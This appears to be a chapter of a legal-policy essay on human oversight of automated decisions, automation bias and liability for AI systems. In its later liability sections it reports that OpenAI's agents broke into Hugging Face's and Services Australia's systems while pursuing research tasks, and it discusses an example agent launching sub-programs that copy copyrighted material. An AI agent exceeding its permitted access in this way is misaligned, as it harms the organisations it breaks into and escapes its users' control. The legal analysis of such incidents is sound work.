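Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including those used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also mentions the risk that people will rely on the output too much. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

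These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a separate part of the omnibus package, in force since July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Colorado

Colorado passed the first broad state law on automated decisions in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes as a lighter regime. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services.

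Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an organisation must tell people when software will materially influence a decision covered by the Act. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, look at the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". The right to correct data does not extend to scores or predictions, so a person can dispute the data the software used more easily than the results it produced. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so individuals cannot sue under it.

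According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), the state's law applies whenever a score or ranking affects the outcome, even if a person makes the final decision. A company therefore cannot avoid the law by having a person approve every output. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* (2026) that California's new rules, which take effect on the same day as Colorado's, cover only software that replaces human decision-making. They do not apply to a firm if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and can change the decision. Where they do apply, they generally require either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

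The attorney general's department adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. A company that refuses human review as commercially unreasonable must support the refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Relevant factors include the harm to the person and the cost of the review. Enforcement may be delayed because Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to request an injunction, and that the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

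Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that people at an October hearing disagreed about what makes a review meaningful, including whether to judge it by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changes the outcome. Neither is easy to measure. A reviewer who never changes anything may be checking an excellent system or may not be reading the files.

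### How well people correct machines

All these laws rely on a human reviewer to catch a program's mistakes. Psychologists have studied how well people do this since airliners got automated cockpits. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, leads people to miss problems that the system fails to flag and to follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested 80 students on a simulated flight task. When an automated aid failed to mention certain events, the students using it responded correctly to only 59% of them, while students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

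A reviewer can also do harm by overriding correct outputs. Suppose a program is right in a share $a$ of cases. The reviewer corrects a share $c$ of its wrong outputs and spoils a share $o$ of its right ones. Then

$$\text{accuracy after review} = a(1-o) + (1-a)c$$

Human review improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than she introduces by overriding correct outputs. If the program is right 95% of the time and she corrects half of its mistakes, accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points. But if she also wrongly overrides more than about 2.6% of the correct outputs, review makes the decisions less accurate overall.

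Few studies report both rates, but *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) does. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main part of the experiment, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. I calculated the last column of the table from the other two, using the formula above.

| Radiologists | Wrong suggestions corrected | Right suggestions overridden | Program accuracy above which review makes results worse |
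|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 72% |

Experience helped, but even the best group corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. The last column is only a rough guide, because it counts all errors equally, though missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. The radiologists also knew that no patient was waiting for the result.

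More recent experiments with other kinds of work had similar results. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases and advice from a language model. Although all the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, the half who received deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice was sound. Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen job applicants with help from simulated AI systems. Without help, or with an unbiased system, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the system strongly favoured one group, they chose candidates from that group up to 90% of the time.

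Professionals who do this work seem little better at noticing bias. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

The field evidence is more mixed. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could override a program's advice on bail. About 90% of the judges did worse than the program when they overrode it, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other judges did better. In a randomised trial of roughly 1,900 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that a risk score did not make bail decisions significantly more accurate, and that decisions based on the score alone were generally worse than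 the judge's.

The most encouraging study is of a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused the county's program to show staff the wrong risk scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) reviewed those calls and found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Staff could also draw on their conversation with the caller and the family's records.

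When a program makes fewer mistakes, its human reviewers can miss a larger share of them. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search images for a target object. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A clerk who approves an AI agent's payments is also looking for something rare if the agent is usually right. Missed mistakes are tolerable if they are rare and small, but one payment may be for £10,000.

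### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore make things worse. A government can defend a doubtful program by pointing to the official who checks it, which makes it harder for critics to object. The law has then created a moral crumple zone, where the official takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

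Before an agency adopts a program, Green would require it to show that the program suits the task and that the agency's proposed form of oversight works, with evidence from experiments. The public could then examine the agency's case and approve or reject it.

*Loomis* looks like an example of what worries Green, since the court allowed a secret score on the understanding that a judge would treat it with caution. Robodebt fits less well, because the scheme removed officials from the process instead of relying on their oversight. Green's evidence also comes largely from experiments in which the reviewer knew nothing that the program did not. Many real reviews are like that, but reviewers at the Allegheny hotline did have information the program lacked. His test still seems right to me and is easy to apply. An agency can add known errors to the reviewer's work and count how many she finds.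 Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

### When review works

The first condition is that the reviewer has information the program lacked. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. Combining them tended to help when the person alone outperformed the AI. A reviewer who sees only the program's score and the data behind it has little chance of improving on the score, but she may learn something new if she telephones the claimant, such as that the café closed.

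A human reviewer also needs enough time to consider each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months using a system that flagged them for refusal, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of the system, but a review that takes 1.2 seconds cannot be called a medical judgement. Any agency can calculate its own average by dividing its reviewers' hours by the number of cases.

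It is easy to give staff formal authority to override an algorithm, but working conditions can easily undermine that authority. Poland used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff at job centres could change the result, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the campaign group Panoptykon. The reasons they gave included lack of time, fear of trouble with their supervisors and faith in the program. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers at a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth had set a target for staff to keep patients' nursing-home stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. The company said that the tool did not make decisions about coverage, but such a target discourages staff from departing from the prediction when they disagree with it.

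Even a little extra typing can discourage reviewers from rejecting an AI system's wrong suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in an image-labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction for each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so an agency might do well to choose sceptical reviewers. It could also have reviewers commit to their own answers before they see the program's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found in an experiment with 199 people that designs of this kind reduced reliance on wrong advice, though participants liked them less.

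Whether human review improves accuracy also depends on who starts it. Suppose a program is right in 95% of all cases but in only 60% of the refusals that people appeal, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. A reviewer who corrects half of the wrong outputs and spoils a fifth of the right ones would reduce accuracy from 95% to 78.5% if she checked every case. If she checked only the appeals, she would raise accuracy among them from 60% to 68%.

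Relying on appeals is risky because few people make them. Patients in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to America's public health insurance for older people, appealed only 11.7% of refusals of prior approval in 2023, according to the health research group KFF. Insurers at least partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that patients appealed. Many of these refusals did not involve software, but automation makes refusals cheaper to issue without making them easier to appeal. A sensible agency would therefore also have someone check a random sample of uncontested refusals.

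### What a hearing offers besides accuracy

Coglianese argues that a hearing has important purposes beyond getting the right answer, and that the *Mathews* test leaves them out. He expects good software to pass that test easily, since it can reduce both errors and costs. Human hearings are not especially accurate. Among the 15 busiest judges in one American office that hears disability appeals, the share of applicants who won ranged from under 10% to over 90%.

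Coglianese thinks people also need someone to listen to them, acknowledge their situation and show concern, particularly when a decision will change their lives. This fits Tyler's finding that people judge an authority largely by how it treats them. Coglianese proposes a right to human empathy rather than a right to a human decision, which he argues would preserve the errors and prejudices of human decision-makers. Software would decide, and staff would use the time it saves to talk to people. One study he cites found that US federal employees spend only about 2% of their working time communicating with people outside their agencies.

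I find this persuasive when the program is good and its rule is simple. A widow whose pension a computer has calculated correctly may well want a kind person to explain it, but she gains nothing from letting that person recalculate it by hand. It is less persuasive when the claimant thinks the program is wrong. An employee who listens carefully but can change nothing is much like the branch employee who tells a customer that head office refused her loan. Her empathy might even do some harm if it persuades people to accept a decision they could have overturned. Even if she cannot decide the case herself, she should at least be able to suspend the decision and send it, with what the claimant has told her, to somebody who can.

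## Liability of developers, deployers and users

Unlike a refusal of benefits, a physical injury cannot be reversed on appeal. Suppose a shop delivers groceries with robots steered by a machine-learning system, and one of them hits a pedestrian and breaks her hip. She could seek compensation for her treatment and lost wages from the developer that trained the system, the shop that deployed it or the customer who placed the order. The liability rule determines what she has to prove against each of them.

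### Four routes to compensation

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The pedestrian has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused her injury. She can't point to a faulty line of code, because the robot's behaviour comes from its training. She has to find a careless human choice, such as testing the robot only in dry weather, and show that a better choice would have prevented the collision. Even the developer may not know whether it would have, since retraining changes how a system behaves in many situations at once.

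Under strict liability, the defendant pays whether or not it took care, so the injured person has to prove only the harm and its cause. But common-law courts have traditionally limited this rule to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals.

Product liability concerns the condition of the product. American courts recognise manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A manufacturing defect occurs when an individual item departs from its design, which seldom applies to software because every copy is the same. For a design defect, many courts require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which involves much of the same difficulty as proving negligence.

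Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it supervised them carefully. This rule would help a pedestrian injured by a shop's robot if the law treated the robot as an employee. However, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a program as the instrument of whoever uses it, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The shop therefore cannot blame the robot, but the pedestrian may still have to show that the shop itself was at fault.

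| Rule | What the pedestrian proves | Main difficulty with a learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, lack of reasonable care, causation and harm | Finding the careless choice and showing that it mattered |
| Strict liability | Causation and harm | Persuading a court or legislature to apply the rule |
| Product liability | A defect, causation and harm | Showing what a safer system would have looked like |
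| Vicarious liability | A wrong by an employee in the course of work | The program is not an employee and cannot commit a wrong |

The law of agency also governs what a principal and a human agent owe each other. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent allowed to spend up to $100 on sending a document overnight. If he spends $150, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself. A shopping program has no money of its own, so when it overspends, the user bears the loss unless the seller or developer agrees to. Riedl and Desai also worry that a program might choose a seller who charges $450 over one who charges $425 because the company behind the program has a deal with the first. A human agent who did this would breach a duty of loyalty to the buyer, but the buyer may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

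### How liability affects a firm's choices

Liability also gives firms a reason to prevent accidents. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of reasonable care as a comparison of costs in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. In its modern form, the test treats a firm as negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost $B$ is lower than the expected harm it prevents:

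$$B < (p_0 - p_1) \times L$$

Here $p_0$ is the chance of an accident without the precaution, $p_1$ is the chance with it, and $L$ is the loss. Suppose extra safety tests cost $50,000 and cut the chance of a $10 million harm from 2% to 1%. The tests reduce expected harm by 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000, which is more than they cost, so a firm that omits them is negligent.

A firm with plenty of money would run the tests under either negligence or strict liability. Under strict liability, its expected cost is $150,000 with the tests and $200,000 without them. Under negligence, it pays only $50,000 if it runs the tests, because it owes nothing for accidents that happen despite reasonable care. The victims bear the $100,000 of expected harm that remains after testing.

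The choice between negligence and strict liability affects whether a firm offers the service. Suppose the robots earn $120,000 before the costs of tests and accidents. Under negligence, a careful firm pays only for the tests and makes $70,000, although the tests and the remaining accidents together cost society $150,000. Under strict liability, the firm would also pay for the accidents, lose $30,000 and probably stop. This is a good reason for strict liability when the activity is dangerous even if done carefully. Strict liability is less attractive if customers value the service at far more than they pay for it, because the firm might then withdraw a service worth having.

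The calculation also changes when a firm cannot pay for all the harm it causes. A firm with only $2 million to lose treats a $10 million accident as a $2 million accident. Under strict liability, the tests reduce the firm's expected liability by only 0.01 × $2 million = $20,000, so it skips them. The table gives the expected cost to firms of different sizes, assuming that courts always identify carelessness.

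| Firm's assets | Rule | Cost with tests | Cost without tests | Does it run them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Strict liability | $70,000 | $40,000 | No |
| $2 million | Negligence | $50,000 | $40,000 | No |
| $3 million | Strict liability | $80,000 | $60,000 | No |
| $3 million | Negligence | $50,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| $20 million | Strict liability | $150,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| $20 million | Negligence | $50,000 | $200,000 | Yes |

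The firm with $3 million behaves better under negligence because running the tests frees it from liability. But this advantage depends on victims being able to prove carelessness. If they win only a fifth of the cases they deserve to win, even the richest firm expects to pay $40,000 for omitting the tests, which is less than the tests cost. Such a low success rate is easy to imagine with learned systems. This closely parallels Nagin's conclusion about crime, that the certainty of a sanction matters more than its severity.

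### Insurance and compulsory cover

Insurance can restore the incentive that a small firm lacks. If an insurer covers the full $10 million and ignores its own expenses, it charges the firm $200,000 if it skips the tests and $100,000 if it runs them. Running the tests then costs the firm $50,000 and saves it $100,000 in premiums. But the insurer must be able to check that the firm ran the tests, since a firm that pays the same premium either way has no reason to run them.

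A firm with $2 million would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because the premium and the tests together cost $150,000, while going without both costs it an expected $40,000. This is an argument for compulsory insurance, which many countries already require of motorists.

AI systems are harder to insure than cars. Motor insurers can calculate premiums from decades of claims, and one driver's mistake rarely makes thousands of others crash. Insurers of AI systems lack such a record, and a faulty update could make the robots in every shop fail at once, leaving an insurer that covered them all to face all the claims together. Some insurers have preferred to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A government that makes insurance compulsory would in effect ban any activity that no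 insurer will cover.

The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power. Private insurers would cover only part of the possible cost of a reactor accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Under the current version, the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute to a common fund, up to a fixed amount for each reactor. Together, these provide about $16 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. Congress would then have to decide whether to compensate victims for losses above that limit.

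A common liability fund gives each company a financial interest in the safety of the others. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Shared liability was plausibly one reason, although they also feared stricter regulation and public hostility. The few companies that train the most capable AI models could form a similar fund, and they understand one another's technology better than an insurer does.

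Sharing losses weakens each developer's incentive to prevent them. If ten developers split every loss equally, tests that prevent $100,000 of expected harm save only $10,000 for the developer that pays for them. The other nine therefore have to inspect its work or charge it more when it is careless. A federal regulator helped nuclear operators with this problem by licensing every reactor.

The other weakness is the limit on liability, which has the same effect as a shortage of assets. A $2 million limit on a $10 million harm leaves the firm with the same $20,000 incentive to run the tests. A limit may be a reasonable way to make insurance available, but it weakens deterrence most for the disasters people fear most.

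### Weil's proposal for uninsurable risks

No fund could compensate everyone for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and the courts might not survive it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil therefore proposes making developers pay for uninsurable risks when the same kind of fault causes a smaller accident that the courts can handle. The developer would compensate the victim for her own loss and also pay punitive damages for the larger harm it had risked.

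Suppose a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, which amounts to an expected harm of $1 million. The developer and its insurers could pay at most $1 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit after the catastrophe costs them an expected $10,000. The same weakness has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident. To make the developer bear the missing $990,000, a court would set the punitive damages in the smaller case at

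$$\frac{0.00001 \times (\$100\text{ billion} - \$1\text{ billion})}{0.01} = \$99\text{ million}$$

A developer that expected such an award would have a reason to fix the weakness, which would also reduce the risk of harms that could never come to trial. OpenAI's July 2026 attack on Hugging Face looks like the kind of event Weil has in mind, since the agents' behaviour was far more alarming than the compensable damage.

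The main problem is that a jury would have to choose between experts who disagree enormously about the probability of catastrophe. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the award in the example would be $990 million, and if it were 1 in a million, the award would be $9.9 million. Weil could reply that ignoring the risk treats it as zero, which is also a guess and probably a worse one. His method also requires a smaller accident to come first, so courts would have no chance to use it on a system that behaved perfectly until it caused a disaster.

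American law would have to change as well. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The $99 million award is just under ten times the $10 million loss. Many developers could not pay such sums without insurance, and several states forbid insurance against punitive damages. A legislature could solve some of these problems with a statute that sets the charge in advance, which would work more like a tax on dangerous systems and would not depend on an accident happening.

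### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has made the largest change to the law in force. Under its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software counts as a product, and its manufacturer is strictly liable for defects. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, which many law firms still give. The 1985 directive continues to cover only products from before 9 December, so neither law would have covered products launched on that day. The EU corrected the mistake in May.

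A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must take into account any ability of the product to keep learning after its release. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this considerably easier. If a robot of the new generation hit the pedestrian, her case might go as follows:

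1. She presents enough facts, such as a video and her medical records, to make the claim plausible.
2. At her request, the court orders the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. The court can protect trade secrets while the parties use them.
3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It does the same if she shows an obvious malfunction during normal use.
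4. If the manufacturer discloses everything but the system is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.
5. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Houston's teachers, who could not check the secret program that rated them, would have benefited from a rule like the third step.

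Manufacturers can normally escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the cause was software under their control, including an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it into service also counts as a manufacturer, which could include a deployer that retrains a developer's model. Manufacturers are also not liable if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This "development risk" defence, which countries may restrict, leaves a small part of Matthias's responsibility gap open.

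Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. If a bank's AI agent sends a customer's £10,000 to a stranger, the directive does not cover the loss. Hugging Face and Services Australia could not have claimed under the directive after OpenAI's agents broke into their systems, because they are organisations.

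In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume a causal link in some cases. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025. Someone who suffers discrimination or a purely financial loss therefore relies mainly on national law.

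#### Progress in national law

EU member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law, and most were slow to prepare. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reports that about two months before the deadline, only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Another 12 countries had begun, and the remaining 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published on 4 December, notes that the government had not yet produced a draft.

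The delay affects claimants because an EU directive does not normally give one private party rights against another until national law adopts it. Where a country is late, an injured person would have to rely on a court reading existing law in their favour, or sue the government for failing to adopt the directive. National versions will also differ a little. Finland and Sweden, for example, have dropped the word "excessive" from the test of difficulty, which makes the presumption easier for claimants to use.

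Britain is considering a similar change. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and the government would then have to decide whether to legislate.

### Two decided cases

The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that a claimant may need to prove little when a company's program gives wrong information. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It suggested that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount later. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* explains that the chatbot also linked to a page that contradicted this.

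A tribunal in British Columbia found an airline liable to a man for negligent misrepresentation. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, he had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that he relied on the statement and lost money as a result. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that he received $650.88 in damages.

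Moffatt did not have to explain how the chatbot produced the wrong answer. The tribunal held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and the error itself was much of the evidence. In practice, that is close to strict liability. But small-claims decisions don't bind other courts, and in this case the correct answer was on the airline's own website. A developer whose chatbot gives wrong medical advice could defend itself better, with evidence of its tests and warnings.

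*Benavides v. Tesla* involved far more money and a bystander who had never agreed to use the product. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. When he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

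According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, for a fatal Model S crash in Florida. The same strategy had succeeded in an earlier trial about a driver who had been drinking. Judge Beth Bloom rejected the claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation but let a jury consider the design and the warnings. Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that McGee admitted he had driven unsafely, but Bloom held that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

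One main question at trial was whether Autopilot's design was defective because drivers could switch it on in unsafe conditions and it did not monitor their attention well enough. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a defence-side commentary, describes the other main question as whether Tesla's marketing had exaggerated what the system could do. The plaintiffs could therefore focus on people's decisions about the product without explaining how a learned system worked internally. Future claimants will probably copy this approach, since showing that a safeguard was missing is much easier than showing why a model misread a scene.

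In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the award as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's third of about $129 million, because Florida makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share. Under the EU's directive, a manufacturer owes a victim the same amount even if a third party's mistake contributed to the harm. Tesla would therefore have owed the entire $129 million and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. The directive does not provide for punitive damages.

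Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (Kang, 2026) reports that business groups warned the court that the verdict could stifle new products. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer ones, according to *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026). Both effects are possible, and a single verdict is little evidence of which is larger. In November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to overturn the verdict.

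### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The intrusions by OpenAI's agents in 2026 raised a different problem, because hacking laws usually require intent. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentional access to a computer without permission. It lets victims who have lost at least $5,000 sue, but a company can reply that it did not intend its agent to break in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that intent requirements could limit the use of hacking laws. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

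The next day Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Their bill has separate tests for the two kinds of company. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, describes them as follows:

- An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer would be liable, under both civil and criminal law, if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

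Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop offences.

The operator's test is hard to apply because recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and it is unclear how an agent could do that in the legal sense. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes an earlier outline in which Hawley applied the word to users who deploy agents "in a reckless way". That version is easier to apply because a court can ask what the user knew and ignored.

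The developer's test is closer to negligence, since "had reason to know" covers a company that should have tested for hacking ability but did not. After the Hugging Face attack, a leading developer could hardly claim to be unaware of the danger. A court could reasonably order compensation under this test, but the test is more troubling as a basis for prison. Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to face possible imprisonment, which criminal law normally reserves for people who did more than overlook a risk.

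Congress had not passed the bill by early November, and it will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027. Another proposal, the AI LEAD Act from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley). Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

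Some plaintiffs are suing under existing laws. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's hacking and unfair competition laws, and OpenAI is contesting the case. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and Sam Altman personally and, as Dickinson Wright notes, wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. Such an order could change the company's behaviour more than damages would, but a judge would have to supervise a technology that changes every few months.

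### Contracts that move the risk

Developers can use contracts to pass liability on to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one major AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If a bank uses this provider's agent and the agent sends a customer's money to a stranger, the bank has to compensate the customer and may be unable to recover the money from the provider.

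A contract term that makes the deployer bear the cost of an AI system's mistakes can be sensible when the deployer controls the risk. A bank that deploys an AI agent, for example, decides which accounts the agent can reach and can limit its payments to £10,000. But only the developer can retrain the model, and it has less reason to prevent mistakes if it bears none of their cost. A very large customer might negotiate better terms or go elsewhere, while a small shop will probably accept whatever it is offered.

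A contract cannot normally take away the rights of someone who never signed it, so the pedestrian could still sue the developer of the delivery robot. Under the EU directive, manufacturers cannot use a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person, even one who signed it. Companies may still divide the cost among themselves. For example, a manufacturer can agree not to reclaim the money from a small software firm that supplied a component.

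### Risky agents, operational agency and dogs

Legal scholars have proposed several ways to handle cases where an AI agent does something that would be a wrong if a person did it deliberately. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School suggest that courts stop looking for the machine's intentions. The law could instead treat an AI program as though it intended the natural consequences of its actions, or ask whether the people who designed and used it took reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin also argue that a company should not be held to a lower standard of care because it replaced a human agent with an artificial one.

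This last principle is simple and hard to dispute. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Australia's Medicare portal while researching medical spending, the company could not have excused itself by saying that it had only asked for a report. The principle works less well when there is no human equivalent. No employer has had to supervise 1,200 employees who exchange 70,000 messages in a few days, as OpenAI's agents did around the Hugging Face attack, so a court would have little precedent for deciding what reasonable care means.

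*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts examine the evidence by studying three features of the AI system as substitutes for a mental state. The system's pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its capacity to predict results for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. The court would then graph how people, companies and programs influenced one another, and use the graph to divide the blame among developers, deployers and users, without making the AI system a defendant.

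In the main example, a user asks a program called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches several other programs, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. A copyright owner may struggle to hold either the user or the developer liable, because the user gave a general, lawful instruction and the developer can argue that its tool has many lawful uses. A graph would at least show the court who configured CreatorBot to launch other programs and who could have restricted what they copied.

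The evidence about safety features would probably be the most useful, because people chose those features and could have chosen others. The pursuit of goals is a poor substitute for intent, because every AI agent pursues goals, whether its developer wanted it to steal or merely failed to prevent it. A court also needs to know what the developer could foresee, which may differ from what the system could predict. The method would require experts, which favours the party with more money.

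Harvard's Berkman Klein Center likens the person who runs an AI agent to the owner of a dog, a comparison that a jury can easily understand. A dog cannot be sued, but its owner may have to pay for a bite she did not intend. Many American states make owners strictly liable for bites. Elsewhere, the owner may be liable only if she knew or had reason to know that the dog was dangerous, which resembles the test for developers in Hawley and Murphy's bill. The keeper of a tiger is strictly liable whether or not it has attacked anyone before. A legislature could similarly distinguish an agent that books restaurants from one that can break into computers.

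Comparing an AI agent's user to a dog's owner is misleading about who controls the risk. A dog's owner trains it and holds the lead, while the breeder seldom has anything to do with it after the sale. Developers of AI agents often run them on their own computers, can see what they do and can change the behaviour of every copy overnight. If only users were liable, someone who asked an agent for a market report would have to pay for a fault she could neither see nor correct. But an office worker who switches off her agent's safeguards and gives it stolen passwords deserves most of the blame for what it does.

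## Legal status and identity for AI agents

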